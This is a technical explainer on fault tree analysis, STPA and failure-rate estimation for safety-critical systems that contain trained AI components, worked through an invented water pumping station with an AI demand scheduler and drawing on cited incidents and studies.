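In the operator's first row, no alarm arrives and the operator assumes that all is well. This was part of what happened before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, although the alarm software involved was a conventional component. The account below follows the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout.

At 2.14 p.m., the alarm function stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The operators' screens still showed data from the grid, and the operators had no indication that the alarms had stopped. Over the next 40 minutes, the main server running the alarm software failed, followed by its backup. Technical staff restarted the main server shortly after 3 p.m. but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

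Between 3.05 and 3.42, three high-voltage lines disconnected after sagging into trees. Other companies telephoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators had difficulty reconciling these reports with their own system, which was raising no alarms. Another major line disconnected just before 4.06, and the failure then spread too fast for anyone to stop, cutting off power to about 50 million people.

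The lost alarms were one of several causes of the blackout. The task force also blamed overgrown trees and poor preparation, and the regional body that should have been watching FirstEnergy's grid had problems with its own monitoring software. But working alarms would have given the operators time to act. The investigators' simulations indicated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4.06 could have prevented the wider collapse.

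*An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), which classifies software failures from bug reports, distinguishes signalled failures from silent ones. An alarm that sounds only when something is wrong fails silently by design, because the operator hears nothing whether the station is healthy or the alarm has failed. This ambiguity is the important detail for a propagation table.

A common answer is a heartbeat, a message sent every minute or so to confirm that the sender is running. Its absence triggers an alarm. However, a heartbeat shows only that the part of the software producing it is running. FirstEnergy's screens kept displaying data after the alarm function had failed, so a heartbeat from the display software would not have revealed the failure. A better test sends a harmless practice alarm along the whole path, from the station's controller to the operator's screen, and warns the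 operator if it doesn't appear.

The pumping station's alarms, overrides and schedules all use the mobile link, so the operator's rows in the table are not independent of the scheduler's. This dependence matters when the analyst calculates how often several protections fail together.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the assumption behind tables like this one. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents also arise from interactions between components that all work as specified. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The probable explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, as engineers knew they could, and the software registered it as touchdown. The software then shut down the engines while the lander was still well above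 the surface, even though both it and the legs had done what their specifications required.

The pumping station can fail in a similar way. Suppose a manager has told the scheduler to pump mostly at night, when electricity is cheaper. The low-level alarm was set when the pumps ran during the day and slowed the fall in the tank's water level. It then sounded with about 30 minutes of water left, and the operator's instructions still allow 30 minutes to respond. With the pumps now off during the evening peak, the remaining water lasts only 20 minutes, so the taps can run dry even if the alarm sounds at the set level and the operator responds within the permitted time.

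The table catches this only if "wrong" means failing to meet the district's needs. The schedule is then wrong but plausible, and analysts can use the table to trace the error to the taps. If "wrong" means departing from the specification, the schedule is correct and every row reads "nothing wrong". The first meaning is clearly better for this purpose. Leveson's objection still applies, because nothing in the table prompts anyone to compare the alarm level with the new pumping pattern.

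Her own method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers, whether people or machines, issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe in one of four ways:

- The controller does not give it.
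- The controller gives it.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last step is to work out why a controller might do any of these things, including how its model of the system's state could be wrong.

The four ways resemble the failure modes at the start of this section. However, analysts use a failure table to consider whether the scheduler's command is faulty, and STPA to identify when a command would be dangerous even if it is exactly what the designers intended. For example, "Leave the pumps off until night" is safe with a full tank and mild weather, but unsafe when the evening peak will drain the tank faster than the operator can respond. An analyst who writes down that condition has a good chance of noticing the alarm level.

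Defenders of fault trees can reply that the finding fits into a tree once someone has made it, because a tree's events need not be breakages. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) gives the example of a relay that closes at the wrong time because of a signal from upstream. The relay has not failed, but the handbook still counts its untimely closing as a fault that belongs in the tree. "The scheduler leaves the pumps off before a high evening peak" can be an event in the same way.

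Dong and colleagues describe this kind of conversion for HAZOP findings in systems with machine-learning components. They warn that direct conversion is difficult because one deviation can have several causes and consequences, so they first write out each chain from cause to consequence. The causes become the tree's basic events, the consequences become its top events, and the analyst adds logic gates to show how the events in between combine. The same steps should work for STPA findings, although a probability may be hard to supply. For example, an alarm level that no longer suits the pumping pattern will be inadequate every time the evening peak is high enough, until somebody changes it, so it doesn't have a yearly rate as a random fault does.

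Medicine already uses a similar combination. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) adapt a procedure from radiation oncology to clinical work that includes a trained model. A clinic maps the whole process, lists how each step can fail, and then draws fault trees. They recommend this partly because faulty outcomes are often due to the workflow rather than a technical failure, though they give no figures for how often. Leveson makes a similar point.

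Few experiments compare what the methods find. In one published in 2015, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner asked 21 students to apply STPA, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (a table of how each part can fail and what follows) to three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements than the other two but took these inexperienced analysts longer. In a 2019 case study, Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on a car's collision avoidance system and found that the two methods gave similar results.

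Neither study could show which method would have prevented more accidents, and results from students may not apply to experienced engineers. The extra time is also a burden for a small water company. Such a company could reasonably use STPA only for the loops that contain a trained model or a person, such as the scheduler's control of the pumps and the operator's control of the valve, and use the simpler table for the generator and the wiring.

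## Fault trees: working back from the loss of a service

A failure table covers one fault at a time, so it doesn't show which faults must occur together for the district to run out of water. To find those combinations, the analyst builds a fault tree, starting with the loss of the service and asking at each step what would be enough to cause that event.

Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that building a fault tree by joining the rows of the table produces an incorrect model, because the table has no structure to ensure that its list of causes is complete or to show which causes overlap. They suggest using the table to check the tree instead.

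Their handbook comes from NASA, which itself relied on such tables for years. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, which discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Defining the top event

Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often, usually because they never checked it with the person who will use the result. They advise writing down what counts as success and defining the top event as falling short of it. The top event for a crewed launch could be loss of the mission, the vehicle or the crew, and each would probably lead to a different tree.

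For the pumping station, the top event is that the tank runs dry at some point on a peak-demand day. In this example, a peak-demand day starts at 6 a.m. and is one on which the district uses at least 90% of what the pumps can deliver. On a day with lower demand, the pumps could more easily make up for lost hours of pumping. The example assumes that the neighbouring zone has no water to spare on peak days, so opening the valve would not help, and if the tank runs dry, the taps run dry too.

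The analyst also records the assumptions behind the tree, which here are that the tank starts the day full and that the pumps, pipes and tank do not break. A real study would have to include such breakdowns, but leaving them out keeps this tree small enough to work through by hand.

### From the top event to the basic events

Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to "think small". If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The water company may have turned off the supply, but that is several steps further back, and an analyst who jumps straight to it may overlook a burst pipe in between.

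The tank empties because the pumps deliver too little water for too long. Within the limits of this study, that can happen in three ways: the pumps have no power, they follow a wrong schedule, or they receive no commands. Any one is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. An AND gate joins events that must all occur to cause a failure, such as the loss of both the grid and the generator.

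- **Tank empties on a peak-demand day** (OR)
  - Pumps have no power (AND)
    - Long grid outage
    - Generator fails
  - Pumps follow a wrong schedule (AND)
    - Scheduler sends a wrong schedule
    - Limit check misses it
    - No override arrives in time (OR)
      - Operator misses it
      - Link down later in the day
  - Pumps receive no commands (AND)
    - No schedule arrives (OR)
      - Scheduler produces no schedule
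      - Link down in the morning
    - Fallback rule fails

These labels stand for longer definitions. Stamatelatos and colleagues want each event to state exactly what the fault is and when it occurs, even if the analyst has to draw a bigger box. Four of the labels need this:

- **Long grid outage.** The power cut lasts long enough to empty a full tank.
- **Wrong schedule.** The scheduler sends a schedule, at six or later in the day, that would empty the tank if the pumps followed it. The words "or later" come from checking the tree against the failure table, which includes a second schedule that arrives unrequested at midday.
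- **Limit check misses it.** The wrong schedule is within the controller's fixed limits. The check itself has not broken, because it was only ever able to reject extreme schedules.
- **Fallback rule fails.** The controller freezes while waiting for a schedule that never comes. A frozen controller would also ignore an override, so the operator does not appear in this branch. The example assumes that the controller does not freeze when it rejects a schedule, since one has arrived.

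A wrong schedule can do harm only if the mobile link is working at six to deliver it. Under the handbook's No Miracles Rule, the analyst assumes that a component works normally if its normal operation would pass a fault along, so the tree leaves this condition out. A link failure could block a wrong schedule, but the analysis should not rely on that happening.

The events under an AND gate also need care if one affects another. The operator only has to catch the wrong schedules that passed the limit check, and these are probably harder to spot than the ones it rejected. The operator's miss rate should therefore be estimated from those schedules alone. A drill using obviously wrong schedules that the check would have rejected would overstate the operator's reliability.

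### Where to stop

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, recommend that a tree used to calculate probabilities stop at component failures for which data can be obtained. Breaking components down further can make the result worse. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees with too much detail than with too little, and point out that a single valve can have over a hundred parts, most with little or no failure data.

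The same reasoning applies to a trained model. Nobody has failure rates for its internal parameters, but a water company can count how often the scheduler sends a schedule that would have emptied the tank. The analyst can therefore stop the fault tree at the kinds of output the model produces.

Even when data are missing, the handbook calls for more detail if an event may not be independent of others in the tree, for example because they share a power supply. If the supplier will not say what the scheduler depends on, a diamond in the tree serves the same purpose as "unknown" on the map. It is the standard symbol for an event left undeveloped because it matters little or because information is unavailable.

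### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

A cut set is any combination of basic events that would cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave too few to cause the top event. For example, a long outage, a generator failure and a loss of the mobile link would together empty the tank, but the first two would empty it on their own, so only that pair is minimal.

To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst works down from the top. Each OR gate splits a list of events into alternatives, and each AND gate makes the list longer. For the wrong-schedule branch, this gives:

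wrong schedule AND check misses it AND (operator misses it OR link down later)

= (wrong schedule AND check misses it AND operator misses it) OR (wrong schedule AND check misses it AND link down later)

The analyst then removes repeated events within each list and deletes any list that contains every event in a shorter list. For the pumping station's tree, this leaves five minimal cut sets.

Removing repeats matters most when several protections share a part. Suppose the neighbouring zone does have water to spare, so the operator can either override the schedule or open the valve. Both commands use the same mobile link, which is down with a probability of 0.005, so the chance of losing both to a link failure is also 0.005. Treating the two as independent would give 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, and understate the chance by a factor of 200.

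*PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) also defines the reverse of a cut set, called a minimal path set. This is a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. One path set here consists of the generator failing, the limit check missing a wrong schedule, and the fallback rule failing. If none of these happens, no route in the tree can empty the tank, whatever the scheduler, the link and the operator do. A company could use this set as a list of what to test before the summer, although a test of the limit check would have to include subtly wrong schedules.

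### Putting numbers on the gates

If the events under a gate are independent, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

- **AND gate:** P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- **OR gate:** P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For two events, the OR formula becomes p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The subtraction prevents days on which both events occur from counting twice.

With a third kind, the voting gate, the output event occurs when at least k of n input events occur. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) gives the example of a container with three compression seals, each with a failure probability p of 0.001. The probability that at least two fail is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.000003.

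In the same example, the container can lose its seal in two ways. In one, at least two compression seals, a metal seal and a plug all fail independently, with a probability of about 3 in a trillion. In the other, a common cause defeats the seals and a contamination tape also fails, with a probability of 1 in a million. The second is over 300,000 times more likely, so adding a fourth compression seal would make almost no difference.

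The probabilities for the pumping station are invented, and all of them apply to a single peak-demand day.

| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Long grid outage | 0.001 |
| Generator fails | 0.05 |
| Scheduler sends a wrong schedule | 0.01 |
| Limit check misses it | 0.1 |
| Operator misses it | 0.2 |
| Link down later in the day | 0.005 |
| Scheduler produces no schedule | 0.002 |
| Link down in the morning | 0.005 |
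| Fallback rule fails | 0.01 |

Multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set gives:

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Long grid outage, generator fails | 0.00005 |
| Wrong schedule, limit check misses it, operator misses it | 0.0002 |
| Wrong schedule, limit check misses it, link down later | 0.000005 |
| No schedule produced, fallback rule fails | 0.00002 |
| Link down in the morning, fallback rule fails | 0.00005 |
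| **Total** | **0.000325** |

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets is called the rare-event approximation. The total is slightly too high because days on which two cut sets occur together are counted twice. Here the exact calculation gives about 0.000324, a difference of less than half a percent. The approximation fails when the probabilities are large. For two independent events with a probability of 0.5 each, it gives 1, although the chance that at least one occurs is 0.75.

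The tank therefore empties on about one peak-demand day in 3,100. If there were 20 such days a year, this would happen roughly once every 150 years. This estimate assumes the basic events are independent. A shared cause, such as a heatwave that causes the scheduler to make errors while keeping the operator busy elsewhere, could make the tank empty much more often. The scheduler's two probabilities are the least certain inputs, and a company would have to estimate them from tests and operating records.

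The order of events also matters in one cut set, because a later link failure blocks the override only if the operator has not yet sent it. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Grimstad and Morozov, 2024) notes that standard fault trees cannot model such sequences. Dynamic fault trees, however, have gates for order and for spare parts.

### Finding the events that matter most

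Once the cut sets have probabilities, an importance measure shows how much each basic event contributes. Lunt's lecture slides, *Fault Tree Analysis*, list two such measures for individual components, Birnbaum's and Fussell-Vesely. The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is approximately the combined probability of the minimal cut sets that contain it, divided by the probability of the top event.

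The limit check appears in two cut sets, whose combined probability of 0.000205 is 63% of the total of 0.000325. Each of those cut sets contains the check only once, so halving its miss rate would halve both probabilities and reduce the total by about 32%.

The scheduler's wrong schedules appear in the same two cut sets, so they also score 63%. Halving how often the scheduler is wrong would help as much as halving how often the check misses an error. An engineer who studied only the scheduler could overlook the check, which is a conventional component, but comparing each schedule with the current tank level may well be cheaper than retraining the model.

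A barrier with a high score isn't always the one whose loss would matter most to the station. The last column below shows what would happen if each barrier never worked.

| Barrier | Fussell-Vesely importance | Reduction in total if its failure probability halves | Total if it never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit check | 63% | 32% | 0.0022 |
| Operator | 62% | 31% | 0.0011 |
| Fallback rule | 22% | 11% | 0.0073 |
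| Generator | 15% | 8% | 0.0013 |

The fallback rule has a low Fussell-Vesely score because it already works 99% of the time. Without it, the total would be about 22 times higher, and the tank would empty on about one peak-demand day in 140. Fussell-Vesely is useful for deciding what to improve, but a manager who used it to decide what to remove could easily make the serious mistake of removing the fallback rule.

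### Two published trees that contain a trained model

Mercolli and colleagues draw a fault tree for a clinic in which a trained model helps doctors interpret scans. The top event, a patient receiving the wrong treatment, results from either a wrong prescription or a mistake in giving the treatment. On the branch that involves the model, a wrong prescription requires both a faulty output and doctors who fail to notice it. The faulty output results from a fault in either the input or the model.

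They consider the AND gate the most important part of the tree. They argue that a clinic could, in principle, concentrate all its quality checks on the doctors' review and still be safe with an unreliable model, though they recommend having more than one barrier. This argument depends on how carefully the doctors check. If they have come to trust the model and look only at the areas it flags, they will tend to miss the tumours it misses, and the AND gate will offer much less protection than the tree suggests.

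Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, analyse a car that brakes when a trained model detects an obstacle. A second trained model, the monitor, triggers braking when the camera image is unlike the training images, for example because of heavy rain. They write their trees as logical formulas, which in words are:

- **The car fails to brake for a hazard:** the obstacle detector misses the hazard or runs out of time, AND the monitor gives no warning or runs out of time.
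- **The car brakes for no reason:** the obstacle detector reports an obstacle that isn't there, OR the monitor gives a warning when there is no hazard.

Adding the monitor puts an AND gate into the first tree and an OR gate into the second. The car becomes less likely to hit something but more likely to stop for nothing and be hit from behind. Someone who drew only the first tree would miss this added risk. The limit check at the pumping station involves a similar trade-off, because stricter limits would also reject some good schedules. Measuring that effect would need another tree, with a top event such as the station running on its fallback rule unnecessarily.

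In the first tree, "gives no warning" includes cases where the monitor works correctly. The obstacle detector can miss a pedestrian in an image that looks ordinary, and the monitor then correctly gives no warning but provides no protection. Similarly, the limit check can work correctly and provide no protection when a wrong schedule is within its limits.

Yuhas and Easwaran tested the design on simulated city driving with ten levels of rain, eight of them heavier than any in the training images. They calculated risk as probability times severity, with a severity of three for failing to brake and one for braking unnecessarily. The lowest risk score was 0.634 without the monitor and 0.210 with it. The 42.3% reduction they report appears to be the difference between the two scores. The relative reduction is about 67%.

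Neither score is an estimate for real roads, and Yuhas and Easwaran say that their results hold only if the test data match what the car will meet. They also treat successive images as independent, which they admit is unrealistic because the weather hardly changes from one image to the next. They handle timing more carefully. Both models share one small processor, so the monitor can make the obstacle detector miss its deadline, and the calculation allows for this dependence. An analyst who adds an AI monitor to an existing system should check for the same problem.

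### Why "AI fails" is a poor basic event

A single box labelled "AI fails" in the tree breaks the handbook's rule to state what the fault is and when it occurs, and it can cause large errors. Analysts may be tempted to use one anyway, especially when the model's supplier reveals little about it.

At the pumping station, the scheduler can send a wrong schedule, with a probability of 0.01, or no schedule, with a probability of 0.002. If the fault tree combined these faults in a single box, with a probability of about 0.012, no one set of barriers that must fail before the tank empties would be right for both. The limit check and the operator protect against a wrong schedule, while the fallback rule protects against a missing one.

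If the analyst puts all three barriers under one AND gate with "AI fails", the branch has a probability of 0.012 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.0000024. The correct figure for the three cut sets that start with the scheduler is 0.000225, about 94 times higher. Neither fault has to get past all three barriers, so the drawing overstates the protection. Leaving out the barriers makes the branch's probability about 53 times too high.

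Mercolli and colleagues show the same difference by scoring how hard each fault would be to detect, from 1 to 10, though they stress that the numbers are only illustrative. A hardware failure behind the model gets a 1 because staff would notice it at once, while a wrong prediction from an unreliable model gets a 10, so a single score could not describe both faults.

Merging faults is harmless when they have the same consequences and the same barriers apply to them. In Yuhas and Easwaran's simpler design, which has no monitor, a missed obstacle and a missed deadline both mean that the car doesn't brake, and nothing else can intervene. Adding the monitor makes the distinction matter, because a busy processor can delay both models at once.

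Even "wrong schedule" may need splitting. Stamatelatos and colleagues sort a component's faults into three categories, which also work for a trained model:

- **Primary:** the component fails in conditions it was designed for. The scheduler underestimates demand on a day much like those in its training data.
- **Secondary:** the component fails in conditions it was not designed for. The scheduler faces a heatwave hotter than any in its training data.
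- **Command:** the component works properly but receives a wrong signal, or none. The scheduler plans from a tank reading that is eight hours old.

An old reading can result from a failure of the mobile link, which appears elsewhere in the tree. If old readings cause a noticeable share of the wrong schedules, the analyst should give them their own branch, with the overnight link failure as a basic event. An outage lasting from night into day could both cause the wrong schedule and block the operator's attempt to correct it.

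## Estimating how often an AI component fails

The pumping station's fault tree gives the scheduler a 0.01 chance of sending a wrong schedule on a peak-demand day. A real water company could not look this number up, though it often could look up the equivalent number for conventional safety equipment. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) describes one source, the Offshore Reliability Data Handbook, a collection of reliability records that dates back to 1981.

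A pump's failure rate at one site can be used to estimate the rate at another because pumps of the same type wear out in similar ways. Trained models don't wear out, and most forecasting models give the same output for the same inputs, so how often one fails depends on the inputs it receives. The same model might be wrong once a decade in a town with mild summers and several times a year in a holiday resort. The supplier can also replace the model overnight, leaving a failure record for software that no longer schedules the pumps.

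The company can still estimate a probability for one version at one station if it defines a failure it can count. Average forecast error is not enough for this. Silverstein, an expert quoted by S&P Global, objects to judging forecasts by their average error because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". PJM's *Operating Metrics* (2025), for example, gives an average hourly error of 1.81% for June 2025 on the large eastern US grid that PJM runs, but this figure doesn't show how often a forecast was low enough to cause trouble.

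For the scheduler, a miss is a schedule that would have emptied the tank. The company can count misses by running each day's schedule through a simple simulation of the tank, using that day's actual demand. The count then includes wrong schedules that the limit check rejected or the operator corrected, which a record of dry taps would leave out.

### Weighting tests by expected use

Dong and colleagues define the failure probability of a trained classifier as the chance that it gets the next input wrong, given how often each kind of input occurs in use. They call this pattern of use the operational profile. If a share Opᵢ of inputs is of kind i, and the model gets a fraction λᵢ of those wrong, then:

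λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Suppose the scheduler is wrong on 1% of ordinary peak-demand days and 10% of heatwave days, and one peak-demand day in ten falls in a heatwave. Its overall probability of being wrong on a peak-demand day is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.019. Testing the same model on equal numbers of both kinds of day would give 0.055, and testing it during a summer without heatwaves would give 0.01.

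Dong and colleagues warn that developers normally collect balanced data so that a model learns every category well, but such data don't match real use. In their toy example, a model classifies points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.0030. Weighting the cells by expected use raised the average to 0.0049, because the model did worse where points were more common.

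A water company could test its scheduler by replaying past days, but it must leave out any that the supplier used for training. It must also give the scheduler the weather forecast that was available at six that morning rather than the weather that followed, because using the actual weather can make errors look smaller. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested two general-purpose forecasting models on heat demand in Munich and found that their errors grew by 7.4% and 10.1% when they received forecast temperatures instead of actual ones.

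### What a run without failures supports

If the probability of a wrong schedule on any given day is p, the chance of no wrong schedules in n independent days is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this chance is about 5%. After n representative days without a failure, the company can therefore use about 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p.

A bound of 0.01 needs about 300 failure-free peak-demand days. A station with 100 peak-demand days a year could collect them in three years, but a station with the 20 a year assumed for the fault tree would need 15 years. One wrong schedule during that time would raise the bound to about 0.016. A bound of 0.001 would need 3,000 failure-free days, so few companies could support it from operating records alone.

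The true failure probability may be far below the upper bound. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI coding agents wrote the same missile-defence program 69 times, using different models and programming languages. Forty-eight versions passed 200 random tests, which supports an upper bound of 0.015 on each version's failure probability. In a million further tests, 27 of these 48 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times, a rate of about 0.0105. A version with that failure rate has roughly a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

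The rule also assumes that the days are independent. Hot days come in runs, and a scheduler that underestimates demand on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, so ten days from one hot spell are weaker evidence than ten from different summers. Updating the scheduler restarts the count, but the company can recover much of the lost evidence by replaying archived days through the new version, if it has kept the inputs as well as the schedules.

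### Conditions outside the record

Distribution shift occurs when a model's inputs differ from the data used to train or test it. *Challenges, Methods, Data* (2024), a survey of machine learning in water networks, points out that rare events cause such shifts and provide few measurements to learn from. A bound on the failure rate based on 300 mild days is therefore weak evidence of how often the model will fail in the first severe heatwave.

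One such day was 2 July 2026, when demand on PJM's grid reached a record 168,158 megawatts, according to preliminary data reported by ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States. The previous summer record had stood since 2006, so no earlier summer in a forecaster's training data would have had a peak that high.

It is less clear how much worse forecasts become. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), a study of Californian electricity demand, the average error rose by only 3.4% when the temperature was above 30°C. PJM's *June 2025 Hot Weather Update* (2025) likewise reports that its forecast performed well for most of that month's heatwave.

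In the American winter storm of December 2022, by contrast, grid operators' demand forecasts were wrong by an average of just under 10% over two days, according to *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact* from MRO, another regional reliability body. Most of the forecasts were too low. MRO blames wrong weather forecasts, changes in customers' behaviour and the lack of any past data for such cold on a holiday weekend. So an unusual combination of weather and calendar can fall outside a forecaster's experience even when a hot day does not. A 10% underestimate would be serious at a station where peak demand already takes at least 90% of what the pumps can deliver.

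Some of the disagreement about extremes comes from how researchers score the forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with the European weather centre's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when the scores covered only records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better when the scores also penalised false alarms. The AI models missed more records, while the physics-based model predicted more records that never occurred. A water company should count misses separately from false alarms, because an empty tank is much worse than a few hours of unnecessary pumping.

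Those AI models each gave a single forecast, and their training pulls such forecasts towards the average outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI models that produce a set of forecasts to show the range of possible temperatures. Between 39 and 45% of record temperatures were above every forecast in the European centre's own set, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI models. Trained models therefore do not necessarily do worse on extremes. But a scheduler that treated the hottest AI forecast as its worst case would still have underestimated at least 9% of the records.

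### When two models fail together

One response to an unreliable forecaster is to buy another and compare the two. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, of cases. The beta-factor model, a common way to allow for common-cause failures, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures strikes all of them at once and that the rest are independent. For two components with failure probability p:

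P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of the errors are shared, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is 11 times the figure for independent errors. A third forecaster would hardly help, because the shared part would stay at 0.001.

Suppose the pumping station uses a schedule only when two forecasters agree, and an error by either would be large enough to produce a wrong schedule. Replacing 0.01 with 0.0011 in the fault tree reduces the top event from 0.000325 to about 0.00014. However, the forecasters would disagree on about 1.8% of peak-demand days. If the data centre then sent no schedule, the station would depend on a fallback rule that fails 1% of the time. This would add 0.00018 and cancel almost the entire gain. Sending both schedules and letting the controller compare them would be better, because in this example the controller freezes only when no schedule arrives.

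β is hard to estimate. Most recent measurements of shared errors concern language models, and the results vary widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

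*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that the overlap in wrong answers varies widely between pairs of models. On its measure of this overlap, which runs from zero to one, four pairs taking a science test ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. Replacing two mediocre models with two good ones may therefore reduce p and increase β.

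Voting can still improve reliability. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) combined programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. With five programs voting, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

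Ron and colleagues found a similar pattern among their missile-defence programs. Two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the specification required. Even so, voting among three versions reduced average failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

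None of these experiments measured demand forecasters, so a β of 0.1 for the pumping station is only an assumption. The company could not soon estimate β from its own records either. A forecaster with a 1% failure rate fails about three times in 300 days, which is too few to show what share of failures is common to both forecasters. Smaller errors are more frequent, so the company could check whether both forecasters tend to underestimate demand on the same days, although their errors may be more closely correlated in extreme weather.

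Two forecasters can also share errors through their inputs. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that models of different origin can still fail together when they rely on the same faulty evidence, such as readings from one set of sensors. The *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) from ERCOT, the Texan grid operator, describes weather forecasts that misjudged the timing and severity of a cold front. Changes in the weather forecasts fed directly into the forecast of peak demand. PJM's *July 2025 Hot Weather Update* (2025) also traces an error in its demand forecast to a weather model. If both of the water company's forecasters use the same weather forecast, adding a second source of weather data may help more than adding a second forecaster.

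### The tree in a heatwave

A heatwave can affect the scheduler, the grid and the operator at once, even though their designs have nothing in common. Suppose that on a heatwave day the probability of a wrong schedule rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the probability of a long grid outage rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and the probability that the operator misses a wrong schedule rises from 0.2 to 0.5. These are invented values for a bad case, and the Californian result above suggests that an ordinary hot day would be much milder.

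| Minimal cut set | Ordinary peak-demand day | Heatwave day |
|---|---|---|
| Long grid outage, generator fails | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| Wrong schedule, limit check misses it, operator misses it | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| Wrong schedule, limit check misses it, link down later | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| No schedule produced, fallback rule fails | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Link down in the morning, fallback rule fails | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
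| **Total** | **0.000325** | **0.0056** |

The tank is about 17 times as likely to run dry as on an ordinary peak-demand day. Raising the three probabilities one at a time would add 0.0026 in total, but raising them together adds 0.0053. The combined increase is larger because a wrong schedule and an inattentive operator belong to the same cut set, so their increases multiply.

If two of the year's 20 peak-demand days fall in a heatwave, those two days account for about two-thirds of the annual risk, and the tank runs dry about once in 59 years instead of once in 150. Averaging each input over the 20 days and then calculating the tree once would give about once in 82 years, because the averages don't reflect that the bad values occur on the same days. It is safer to calculate the tree separately for each kind of day and then weight the results, as with the scheduler's own failure rate.

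### The operator as a barrier

In a fault tree, a human check on an AI component is one more barrier with an error rate, though safety analysts sometimes treat it as if it made the component's errors harmless. Wen lists typical values from layer of protection analysis, a method in the process industries that multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards. These are 0.1 for an operator failing to respond correctly to an alarm and 0.01 for trained staff under no stress making an error.

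Neither value fits the pumping station well, since a wrong schedule that has passed the limit check may not trigger an alarm until the tank is low. More detailed methods adjust the probability to the circumstances. Wen describes a dataset from the US nuclear regulator that covers 20 influences on performance, including time pressure, fatigue and interruptions. It gives error probabilities for 555 combinations of circumstance and action. The probabilities come from simulated nuclear control rooms, so a water company could use them as a starting point but would still need to test its own staff.

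Operators get almost no chance to catch a wrong schedule in ordinary operation. If the probability of a wrong schedule is 0.01 and the limit check misses one in ten, a wrong schedule gets past the check on one peak-demand day in 1,000, or once in 50 years at 20 such days a year. To estimate how often operators miss one, the company therefore has to insert wrong schedules, in a simulator or under supervision, without telling the operator which day. If operators missed 10 out of 50, the estimated miss probability would be 0.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.34. The probability of the top event would then lie between about 0.00023 and 0.00046 if everything else in the tree were exact.

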